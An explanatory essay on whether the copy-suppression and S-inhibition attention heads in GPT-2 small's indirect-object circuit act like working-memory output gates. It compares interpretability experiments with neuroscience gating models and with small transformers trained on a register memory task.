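# Copy-suppression and inhibition heads in language models: are they output gates?

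## Attention heads and the sentence task in which the suppressing heads were found

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. At each word of a text, a head weighs the words up to that point and copies information from some of them. Much of this copying helps the model reuse what has already come up, such as a name from the previous sentence, but a few heads discourage this reuse. In GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, some heads turn later heads away from a name that the text has repeated, and others lower the score of a word that the model was about to copy.

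How these heads change the numbers inside the model is fairly well established, at least for one small model, but what to call this effect is disputed. One candidate is "output gate", a term from theories of working memory for a mechanism that controls which stored item is read out for use. The rival descriptions are that the heads send a message about position, correct overconfidence or remedy naive copying. The choice matters because a gate should respond to what the task requires, while a correction of overconfidence should depend on how confident the model is, whatever the task.

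### What a head computes

Most of the evidence concerns GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. Each head and each MLP layer then reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The MLP layers process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that whatever one component adds stays in the stream unless another component adds its negative. They saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and called it a kind of "memory management".

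A head computes three vectors from the residual stream. At the position i that receives information it forms a query, and at each position j up to and including i it forms a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

Here x is the residual stream and each W is a matrix that training has fixed. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, and a function called softmax turns the results into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to one. The head's output at position i is the attention-weighted sum of the values, passed through one more matrix:

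h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

In this formula, the product of W_Q and W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the product W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore normalisation, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

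Because a head's attention weights add up to one, attention that it withdraws from one word has to go to other words. The weights are also never negative, so a head cannot suppress a word by giving it negative attention, but its OV circuit can write a vector that counts against the word it attends to.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream (a step called layer norm) and takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. The result is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as likely.

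### The sentence about Mary and John

The suppressing heads came to light in a study of one narrow task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Mary is the indirect object (IO), and John is the subject, mentioned first at S1 and again at S2. A model can solve the task in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and they varied which name comes first so that a model cannot succeed by always picking the earlier one.

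Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The model ranked the correct name above the subject in 99.3% of cases. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49% because the model also gave probability to words other than the two names.

He, Wu and colleagues re-tested the task in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), using 12 templates and 149 names, and found accuracies between 98.9 and 99.8% for GPT-2 small and five models of the same design. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% for GPT-2 small. Stricter scoring in the second paper might explain the gap, since ranking "Mary" above every other token is harder than ranking it above "John", but this is a guess.

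### The heads that do the work

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the logits and found a circuit, a subset of the model's parts that carries out most of the task. The circuit contains 26 heads, which the table lists in the order they act. L10H7 means layer 10, head 7, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
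| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after John |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | "went" | same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | makes name movers attend less to John |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises Mary's logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers Mary's logit |
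| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | replace the name movers when these are removed |

Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated "John" directly. Induction heads detect it indirectly. A previous-token head has stored at "went" the information that the word before it was "John", and the second "John" matches that information. In ordinary text, induction heads use this kind of match to continue a repeated pattern, predicting that a word will be followed by whatever followed it last time. Here their output instead points to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does so.

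S-inhibition heads copy this information from the second "John" to the final "to", where it enters the queries of the name movers so that these heads attend less to John.

The name movers then produce the answer. On average they give the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of that name's unembedding vector (a correlation above 0.81). To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's OV circuit as if the head attended only to that name, and looked at the resulting logits. For all three name movers, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

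Negative name movers have the same attention pattern as name movers but the opposite output. When Wang and colleagues ran the copying test with the sign of the OV circuit flipped, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. They reliably lower the correct answer's logit, which is odd for a trained component. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later placed them in a wider class of "negative heads", which mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. They argued that L10H7 also does this on ordinary text whenever the model is about to repeat an earlier word.

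Wang and colleagues discovered backup name movers by accident when they removed all three name movers to make sure that there were no others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This loosely defined class consists of the eight heads outside the other classes whose effect after the removal passed a threshold of 2%, and only four of them closely resemble name movers.

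With everything outside it knocked out, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is a good score but doesn't prove that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found some that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also left the role of the MLP layers mostly unexamined. The same behaviour can also come from different circuits. In another study, He and colleagues swapped the outputs of heads at the last token between two prompts with different repeated names, and looked for the smallest number of heads that would switch the answer more than 90% of the time. It took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the five sister models, which differ from one another only in their random seed.

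### Three ways to measure a head's part

**Direct logit attribution** uses the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. If one ignores the layer norm, each logit is a sum too, with one term for each component. The share of a head h in the preference for Mary over John is

⟨h(x), W_U[Mary] − W_U[John]⟩

where h(x) is the head's output at the final "to" and W_U[·] is a token's unembedding vector. A positive number means that the head pushes towards Mary. The head's output is itself a sum over the words it attends to, so the share can be split further by source word, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does to compare the contributions of different parts of a prompt.

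Direct logit attribution takes little compute, but it can mislead. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) constructed prompts on which L0H2, an early head in the small model GELU-4L, scored high. Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left the measured logit difference unchanged, so the score did not reflect anything the head had taken from the prompt.

**Mean ablation** tests the effect of removing a head by replacing its output with an average. Wang and colleagues averaged the output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, for instance that the head is outputting some name, but loses which name it is and the fact that one name occurred twice. They didn't set the output to zero because later components may rely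 on its usual value, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results.

How much mean ablation removes varies from prompt to prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, placed mean ablation of two name movers on a scale where +1 is the head's normal signal, −1 is its signal when the two names trade places, and 0 is halfway between. The median was almost exactly 0 for both heads, but 40% of prompt pairs fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for L9H6, compared with 8% for L9H9. An ablation can therefore be right on average and still push the model into an unnatural state on many individual sentences. Also, if backup heads make up for a missing head, the effect of removing it understates what it normally does.

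**Path patching** isolates one connection. Suppose the question is whether L8H6 affects the answer through the queries of the name movers. Wang and colleagues' procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Mary and John sentence and on its counterpart with three unrelated names, and store what every head outputs in each run.
2. Run the Mary and John sentence again with every head frozen at its stored output, except L8H6, which gets its output from the counterpart. Record what the name movers' queries would now be.
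3. Run the sentence once more, with only those queries replaced and everything after them computed afresh, and see how far the logit difference moves.

All the other heads stay frozen in step 2, so the change cannot reach the name movers through a third head. When the receiver was the final residual stream, patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 made the logit difference drop sharply, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 made it rise. When the receivers were the name movers' queries, the four S-inhibition heads stood out. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field, but warns that by itself it only identifies which heads are important. Finding out what such a head does takes further tests, like the copying test above.

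### Where each kind of suppression acts

S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are easy to confuse because both suppress something. S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, mainly change where later heads attend. They alter the name movers' queries before any name mover has copied a name. Negative name movers are in layers 10 and 11, mostly after the name movers, and lower the score of a word that earlier layers have already promoted. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, a much later OpenAI model, describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position, which is not how they mainly work.

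The two kinds of head also suppress different names, so S-inhibition heads help the task and negative name movers hurt it. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, the logit difference is about 3.1. Removing all four S-inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24, and the model then hardly distinguishes Mary from John. Removing the two negative name movers raises it to 4.07.

Later measurements fit this order of events. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in L9H6 and L9H9, L10H7 responded about seven times as strongly as any other downstream head, as one would expect if it reacts to the name movers' output. McDougall and colleagues found that most of L10H7's effect on the model's prediction error goes directly to the logits rather than through later components. The division is less clean for the S-inhibition heads. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, they found S-inhibition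 heads among those with a direct positive effect on the logit difference, so a small part of these heads' influence seems to bypass the name movers' attention.

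## What an output gate is, and what one looks like in a transformer trained to need it

Working memory holds the few things a person keeps in mind while acting. It has to protect its contents from distraction but also update them quickly when the situation changes. To explain how it does both, gating theories separate the part of the brain that holds information from the part that controls access to it. An input gate controls which information enters memory and where it goes. An output gate controls which stored items affect what the person does next.

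Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014), in *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, define an output gate by its effect on an item in working memory. While the gate is closed, the brain maintains the item, but the item has no influence on behaviour. Once the gate opens, the item starts to guide attention and action. For example, a waiter may remember the orders of three tables but should call out only one of them at the kitchen door.

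### Stripes and gates in the brain

In frontostriatal theories, the prefrontal cortex holds the information, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep inside the brain, work the gates together with the thalamus. In *Making working memory work*, O'Reilly and Frank (2006) built a computer model of this system in which the network learns to control memory. They wanted to eliminate the homunculus, the little person in the head that many earlier accounts tacitly relied on to run working memory.

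Models in this family divide the prefrontal cortex into "stripes", which are clusters of interconnected neurons isolated from neighboring clusters. Each stripe can keep or change its contents independently, so it serves as a memory address.

In the model that Frank and Badre (2011) describe in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, each stripe has its own gating units in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from the cortex. Fourteen "Go" units favour opening the gate and fourteen "NoGo" units oppose it. When the Go units are more active, a unit representing the thalamus and some neighbouring structures opens the gate, unless rival units for other stripes inhibit it. Opening an input gate makes the stripe store the current stimulus. Opening an output gate lets stored information pass from a maintenance layer to an output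 layer, and only the output layer connects to the circuit that selects a response. A dopamine signal trains the Go and NoGo units, rising when a reward is better than expected and falling when it is worse.

Frank and Badre also added a second memory, further forward in the brain, that influences the output gates of the first. They modelled an experiment in which people learned by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each picture. Each picture showed one of three shapes, in one of three orientations, inside a box of one of two colours. People could memorise all 18 combinations, but one version of the experiment had a shortcut, because the shape alone determined the button when the box was one colour, and the orientation alone determined it when the box was the other.

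A network that has learned the shortcut stores the colour in the forward region and both the shape and the orientation further back. The colour only determines which of the other two features passes the output gate and selects the button. If the colour is the one that goes with shape, the shape passes, and the orientation stays in memory without affecting the response. The response circuit then has to learn six associations (three shapes and three orientations) instead of 18.

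### The evidence from brain imaging

Chatham and colleagues looked for output gating with functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. On each trial, participants saw a number, a letter and a wingding (a small pictorial symbol), one after another. A 1 meant only the wingding was relevant, a 2 meant only the letter was, and a 3 meant both were. At the end, they pressed a button to indicate which side of the screen showed the relevant item or items.

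The order of the three was unpredictable. If the number came first, participants could store just the item they would need, which takes only an input gate. If it came last, they had both items in memory and had to select from them, which takes an output gate. Trials with a 3 served as a control, because they filled memory with the same two items but didn't require a choice between them.

In a session outside the scanner, participants were slower when the number came last, and slowest when it then singled out one item. In that condition, the slowest responses also became disproportionately slow. Chatham and colleagues interpret this pattern as characteristic of a gate. They compare it to the effect of red lights, which delay some trips a lot and others not at all, whereas a less direct route adds the same delay to every trip. The result is somewhat surprising because reading out one item should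 be less work than reading out two. One explanation they offer is that opening one gate while keeping another closed is harder than opening both.

In the scans, a region just in front of the premotor cortex responded more strongly to a number that came last than to one that came first. The difference remained after a comparison with letters and wingdings in the same positions. Activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, was also more closely coupled with the left lateral prefrontal cortex when the number came last. People with a stronger response in the premotor region were faster on average (correlations of −0.46 and −0.52 in the two hemispheres), while people with a stronger response in the caudate had a less stretched tail of response times (about −0.5 in both). Brown University (2014), where the study took place, said that selecting from working memory uses circuits similar to those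 for planning movement.

This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. With only 22 participants, the study's correlations are imprecise. The caudate was not more active on average when the task required output gating, perhaps because the scanner's signal depends on the balance between Go and NoGo cells. Stronger coupling between the caudate and the premotor region was also associated with a more stretched tail (0.45 and 0.56), the opposite of the pattern for caudate activity. It isn't obvious why both patterns would hold if they reflect the same gate.

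Later evidence on the anatomy is mixed. Chatham and Badre (2015), in *Multiple gates on working memory*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it supports basal ganglia gates on both the input and the output of memory. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, separately varied the demands on the input gate, the output gate and the choice of movement, and found a distinct scalp EEG signature for each. In 2025, *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* reported activity in the right thalamus when the input gate opened, but no clear sign of it in the basal ganglia, possibly because the experiment had few trials. A transformer has neither a striatum nor a thalamus, so only the computational part of the theory can apply to it.

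### A memory task for a small transformer

Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, asked whether a transformer would develop such gates if its task required them. Some older networks, such as the LSTM, have built-in gates, but an ordinary transformer does not. In April 2026, Soni, Traylor and colleagues published an expanded version under the same title, which added control experiments.

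Both use a text version of the reference-back-2 task, which psychologists designed to put demands on gating in people. In the human version, letters appear one at a time in one of two colours. For each letter, the participant reports whether it matches the letter last stored for that colour, and a cue indicates whether to store or ignore the new letter. The text version replaces the colours with two registers, Reg0 and Reg1, and the letters with numbered symbols. Each step consists of an instruction, a register, a symbol and the answer, which the model must predict.

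The table works through an example from Traylor and colleagues. At the start, Reg0 contains Sym4 and Reg1 contains Sym3.

| Step | Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol in that register | Answer | Contents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | Reg0 | Sym5 | Sym4 | different | Reg0: Sym5, Reg1: Sym3 |
| 2 | store | Reg1 | Sym3 | Sym3 | same | Reg0: Sym5, Reg1: Sym3 |
| 3 | ignore | Reg1 | Sym4 | Sym3 | different | Reg0: Sym5, Reg1: Sym3 |
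| 4 | ignore | Reg0 | Sym5 | Sym5 | same | Reg0: Sym5, Reg1: Sym3 |

The comparison takes place even when the instruction is "ignore", which only means that the new symbol should not replace the old one. Any symbol can appear in either register, so you can't tell from the symbol alone which register it belongs to. To get step 4 right, the model has to skip the two more recent steps, which concern Reg1, and go back to what step 1 stored in Reg0. Memory is "role-addressable" in the sense that an item is fetched by its role (here, its register), regardless of what the item is.

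Simple shortcuts do only moderately well. Always answering "different" is right about two thirds of the time. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried answers "same" whenever an earlier step stored this symbol in this register. It reaches 80% accuracy but fails when a later step has overwritten the symbol.

The models were as small as the task allowed, with two layers, two attention heads per layer, and no MLP layers or layer norm. Traylor and colleagues trained them from scratch for 60 passes over 100,000 ten-step sequences, computing the loss only on the "same" and "different" predictions. For close analysis, they chose one model that answered every test question correctly.

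### Keys as input gates and queries as output gates

In the first layer of this model, the heads at a symbol's position give 85.8% of their attention to the relevant tokens of the same step, so the vector there comes to represent the instruction, register and symbol together. When the model is about to answer, the second layer's heads look up the register in question, giving 70.2% of their attention to the step that last stored something in it.

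Traylor and colleagues argue that the keys of the second layer work as input gates. Keys for steps with an "ignore" instruction receive 0.4% of the layer's attention on average, and keys for steps with a "store" instruction receive 86.8%. The keys also encode the register. Keys that match the register in question receive 92.5% of the attention, compared with 3.3% for keys that don't match.

To show that the keys cause this pattern, the experimenters used path patching. They ran the model on a second sequence in which the stored step's instruction was "ignore" instead of "store", and carried over only the first layer's input to that step's keys in the second layer. Attention moved away from the step in every case. They then changed the step's register instead of its instruction, again patching only the keys, and attention moved to the symbol that the original register had held before that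 step. Making the same change to an older step, whose content a later step had already replaced, had no effect.

On this account, the queries are the output gate. The experimenters changed the register in the current step, which the model has to answer, and patched only the query. Attention moved from the original stored step, which had received 74.1% of it, to the step stored under the other register, and the answer changed accordingly in every test case. Doing this to step 4 in the table would leave the stored items unchanged, but the query would match Reg1 instead of Reg0, so the model would compare Sym5 with Sym3 and the answer would switch from "same" to "different".

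When the experimenters patched a different symbol or instruction for the current step into the query, attention did not change. This suggests the model was not searching for earlier copies of the current symbol, although that strategy could also solve much of the task. No change to the query made the model attend to a step marked "ignore", so the query can select only among items that the keys have made available.

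The transformer's input gate resembles its counterpart in the brain models less closely than its output gate does. In the prefrontal models, a closed input gate keeps a stimulus out of memory. In the transformer, a step marked "ignore" remains in the context and the first layer still summarises it, but its key does not match later queries. This is close to what Chatham and colleagues mean by an item behind a closed *output* gate, which is present but unreachable. The two gates therefore differ more in when the control acts, either when the item first appears or when the model needs it, than in what the model stores.

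### Models that do the task without a gate

The result from one model could be a fluke, so Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more that differed only in their random starting weights. Five answered every test question correctly, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. The researchers then repeated the key and query edits on all of them and counted how often each edit changed the answer in the way expected if the model used a gate.

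Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both edits before halfway through training. Many of the others failed, with scores as low as 49%. In many models, better and worse alike, the training loss fell sharply at the same time as the scores on the edits rose. Traylor and colleagues interpret this as the moment the model learns to gate.

A model can score above 94% on a task designed to require gating and still not respond to the edits as a gated model would. Good performance is therefore weak evidence of a gate, and testing for one requires examining the model's internals. A failed edit rules out this particular division of roles between keys and queries, but it does not rule out gating, because a model might spread the same control over several parts so that no single edit can flip the answer.

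### Taking away the need for a gate

Every attention head has keys and queries, so any transformer might look gated under this analysis. Soni and colleagues tested this by making the task easier in two ways.

In one control, each register has its own set of symbols, and a separate set appears only with "ignore". A model can then learn which symbols to disregard without using the instruction, and it never has to work out which register a symbol belongs to. Models trained on this version developed neither gate. In the other control, the registers again have separate symbols, but ignored symbols come from the same sets as stored ones. The model now needs the instruction, though the symbol alone still identifies the register. These models developed the input gate but not the output gate.

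This is probably the most important result in the enlarged version. The architecture was the same throughout, but the gate appeared only when the same item could fill different roles and the model had to fetch it by role. Attention alone therefore does not amount to output gating as Soni and colleagues define it. O'Reilly and Frank had found the same contrast in brain-inspired networks, where gating helped much less once each register had its own symbols.

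Soni and colleagues also asked whether gated models generalize better to new combinations. They withheld some pairings of symbol and register from training, then tested the models on a mixture of trained and withheld pairings.

| Training | Gates learned | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairings | Accuracy on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5% held out | input and output | 99.7% | 99.8% |
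| Shared symbols, 60% held out | input and output | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Separate symbols per register, ignored symbols mixed in | input only | 77.2% | 94.6% |
| Separate symbols per register and for "ignore" | neither | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The run with 60% held out addresses the concern that accuracy is higher only because each register appears with more symbols in training. With 5% held out, each register appears with 49 symbols, compared with 25 in the control where ignored symbols are mixed in. Holding out 60% lowers the number to 35, and accuracy on unfamiliar pairings remains well above that of either control.

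The models with both gates clearly did best, but the other results don't follow gating as closely. Models with only an input gate did worse on unfamiliar pairings than models with no gate, and the models with no gate did worse on familiar pairings than on unfamiliar ones. Soni and colleagues suggest that the models with no gate rely on memorised patterns that new elements disrupt, and leave the details to future work. Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. The control models had never seen a symbol stored in the other register, whereas the models with shared symbols had seen this for at least some symbols. The test was therefore further from the controls' training, whatever mechanism they used.

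### A third register

According to the brain models, people can hold only a few items in working memory largely because learning to manage more is difficult. A network has to learn both where to store each item and where to read it from, and neither skill is rewarded until the network has learned the other. If so, even a system with plenty of storage should have more difficulty as the number of registers grows.

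A transformer suits this test because the whole sequence stays available to it. When Soni and colleagues added a third register, accuracy levelled off at 95.4%, and training for twice as long made no real difference. Models that had first learned the task with two registers did much better. They exceeded 95% within a few passes through the new data and, by the end of training, scored highest on the edits for output gating. Models that had first learned the control version, with separate symbols, benefited far less. These results are averages over 22 random seeds for each condition.

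The advantage from earlier training suggests that the models carried over a method of looking things up by role, since the control models also had a chance to get used to the symbols and format. It does not rule out storage as one cause of human limits.

### Whether keys and queries can be told apart

Keys and queries affect attention only in combination, which is an objection to assigning one gate to the keys and another to the queries. Soni and colleagues reply that the same holds in the brain, where information can pass an output gate only if it has first passed an input gate. The two operations can still be changed separately. Patching the keys of a step makes that step unreachable, while patching the query moves attention to a different step and leaves every step as reachable as before.

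The reply is valid, but it would also apply to many attention heads that nobody would call gates, because any head that finds earlier tokens by matching will attend elsewhere if its query changes. The control experiments and the finding that the query depended on the register, not the symbol, give the term a more specific meaning.

Soni and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. It covers one task, and they leave open whether gates would form in transformers trained on other tests of working memory. They tried new pairings of symbols and registers but no new symbols. They also point out that transformers can look back at any part of a sequence and need far more training data than people do.

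The main limitation in applying these results to the suppressing heads in GPT-2 is that the models differ. The gated transformers have four heads and were trained only on this task, in which the register is always a separate token. GPT-2 small is much larger and was trained to predict ordinary text, where roles such as subject and indirect object have no labels. The experiments therefore show that attention can implement an output gate when trained on a task that requires one, but not whether a pretrained language model contains one.

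### Five tests of an output gate

None of these works gives a checklist for recognising an output gate in a network not trained to have one, so the following five tests are a synthesis of their definitions and experiments.

1. **The component acts on access to an item that is already stored.** In the definition by Chatham and colleagues, an item behind a closed gate remains in memory and only its influence stops. In a language model, the information about a word should therefore still be there, at the word's own position, while some later component no longer reads it. A component that erases the information, or changes only what the model does after reading it, would not qualify.

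2. **It blocks one item while others pass.** The stripes in Frank and Badre's model have separate gates, so the shape can get through while the orientation does not. A component that weakened every stored item equally would be more like a volume control.

3. **It responds to a role or context that is separable from the item's content.** The control signal was the box's colour in Frank and Badre's model, the number in the imaging study and the register in the transformers. To test a head, one can swap the words while keeping their roles, which should leave its behaviour unchanged, and then swap the roles while keeping the words, which should reverse it.

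4. **It can open as well as close.** The brain models have Go units as well as NoGo units, and the edited queries in the transformers brought attention to a new item as well as taking it away from the old one. A component that can only ever suppress has at most half of what a gate does.

5. **Changing the control signal alone changes what the model reads.** Traylor and colleagues changed the register in the query and left the stored items untouched, and the model compared the current symbol with a different stored one. A mere correlation between a signal and the model's attention would not be enough.

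Some of these tests are easier to pass than others. Attention withdrawn from one word has to go elsewhere, so a shift of attention can look like selective blocking, or even like opening, when it is only a side effect. Dependence on role is harder to establish, because on a narrow set of sentences, a head that reacts to particular words can produce the same attention pattern as one that responds to their roles. The control-signal test also requires changing the signal and nothing else, which is harder in GPT-2 than in a task where the role has its own token.

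## The case that S-inhibition heads are output gates

Of the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads look most like an output gate, because they change which name the model reads while leaving both names in place. No one seems to have called these heads output gates. Soni and colleagues discuss output gating only in small transformers that they trained on a memory task, not in pretrained models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) come close in *Talking Heads*, where they write that inhibition heads "(optionally) block" the attention of the heads that copy names, but they present this as communication between layers. Merullo and Pavlick also worked on the small transformers, so they knew both lines of research. The case for this identification is therefore a reconstruction from experiments run for other purposes.

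### How the heads redirect attention

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51 and copy the signal about the repeated name from there to the final "to". The name movers in layers 9 and 10 compute their queries from the residual stream at "to". The signal makes these queries match the key at the first "John" less well, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary".

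For this to work, the S-inhibition heads only need to pass on which name to avoid, without finding Mary. They specify that name partly by its position and partly by its identity.

### The evidence that they control the name movers

Wang and colleagues found these heads after the name movers, when they asked what makes a name mover attend to the right name. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. They settled on the query at the final "to". They ruled out the values because a name mover copies whatever it attends to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task.

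Path patching into the name movers' query identified four heads, and patching any one of them significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John", which is why the four are called S-inhibition heads.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) later checked the plausible reasoning behind the decision to look only at queries. It traced the inputs to the name movers over 100 prompts in GPT-2 small and ranked the S-inhibition heads first among the inputs to the queries, but only tenth among the inputs to the keys. The architecture explains part of this difference, because what a head writes at "to" cannot change the key of an earlier word. Ranking first among the query inputs is more informative, because many other heads also write at "to".

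No single S-inhibition head accounts for most of the group's effect. Removing all four from Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit lowers its logit difference from 3.10 to 0.24. With only one of them present, the difference is 1.01 for L8H10, 0.92 for L7H9, 0.86 for L8H6 and 0.43 for L7H3. These separate gains add up to 2.26, somewhat less than the gain of about 2.86 from all four heads together.

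This may be one reason why automatic methods can miss S-inhibition heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, a fast method that scores each connection separately, gives these heads low scores and drops some of them when the circuit must be small. A hybrid method that uses those scores only to make a broad first selection, then prunes more carefully, recovered all four heads.

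Merullo and colleagues measured the effect on attention directly, using the name mover L9H9. Their "inhibition score" is L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", and it averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Because attention weights add up to one, L9H9's attention must average at least 0.7 on "Mary" and at most 0.15 on the first "John".

They also split each S-inhibition head's OV circuit into 64 components, each writing along a single direction in the residual stream. In each head, one or two components matched L9H9's QK circuit far better than the rest. Removing the best match from one head at a time usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, though removing it from L7H3 made little difference. The table compares this kind of edit with one of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

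| Change to the S-inhibition heads | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace their outputs with those from a sentence in which Mary and John swap roles | Logit difference | 3.55 | −3.16 |
| Keep only the component of each head that best matches L9H9 | Inhibition score | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Keep only the largest component of each head | Inhibition score | 0.7 | 0.04 |

The last two rows show that the strongest part of what these heads write has almost no effect on L9H9's choice of name. A much narrower part, which L9H9's queries pick up, preserves nearly half the effect by itself.

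### The argument for gating

An output gate should change access to a stored item without changing the item itself. GPT-2's architecture lets information flow only from earlier words to later ones, and the S-inhibition heads write at "to", after both names. They therefore can't change the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John", or the keys and values that the name movers compute from those vectors. Any head whose query matches the key at "John" can still read the name, which fits Chatham and colleagues' description of an item behind a closed gate.

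The blocking is also selective. In the standard task, attention shifts from John to Mary. The blocking remains partly selective when the text repeats both names, since L7H3 and L7H9 still attend mostly to the second "John", according to *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

The strongest evidence comes from changing the control signal while keeping the names the same. Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a sentence in which Mary is the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") and inserted them into the run on the original sentence. The name movers then attended to "John" and copied that name. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model predicted the wrong name almost as strongly as it had predicted the right one. This closely resembles the experiment on the small transformers,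 where changing the register in the query made the model read a different stored symbol.

The resemblance is only partial. Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' entire output and let all later parts of the model respond, whereas the experiment on the small transformers changed only the query. Merullo and colleagues made a narrower edit. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences and swapped only the components that match L9H9. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but reversed the answer in only 35% of cases. They cite earlier work that reversed it in 45.1% of cases using a single direction optimised for the purpose. In the small transformer that Soni and colleagues analysed most closely, the corresponding edit reversed the answer every time. So the narrow signal in GPT-2 is enough to cancel the preference for Mary but often too weak to create one for John.

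The position of the S-inhibition heads also supports calling them output gates. In Soni and colleagues' tests of output gating in small transformers, the changed signal always came from the two first-layer heads and entered the queries of the second layer. The S-inhibition heads likewise feed the queries of the name movers. Anyone who accepts that the small transformers have an output gate therefore needs a reason not to call the S-inhibition heads one. One possible reason is that the signal in GPT-2 might not refer to a role, in which case the two circuits would be wired alike but function differently.

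*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes the opposite view of transformers in general. It compares them to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory of events, and lists executive gating as the first mechanism they lack. In the brain models it draws on, reward-sensitive signals regulate what reaches later processing. GPT-2 has no dedicated gating module and receives no reward while it completes a sentence. But the small transformers had no such module either, and they still learned to control access by role when their task required it. So the lack of a built-in gate doesn't settle whether some heads have learned to work as one.

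### Closing one word raises the others

The word "inhibition" suggests that the heads switch John off, but attention works by comparison. If sⱼ is the score that a name mover's query gives to word j, the attention weight of that word is

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

and the ratio between the two names depends only on the difference between their scores:

A(Mary) / A(John) = exp(s(Mary) − s(John))

Lowering John's score therefore has the same effect on this ratio as raising Mary's by the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover puts 0.40 of its attention on Mary, 0.40 on John and 0.20 on all other words.

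| Change in score | Mary | John | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| John's score falls by 2 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Mary's score rises by 2 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

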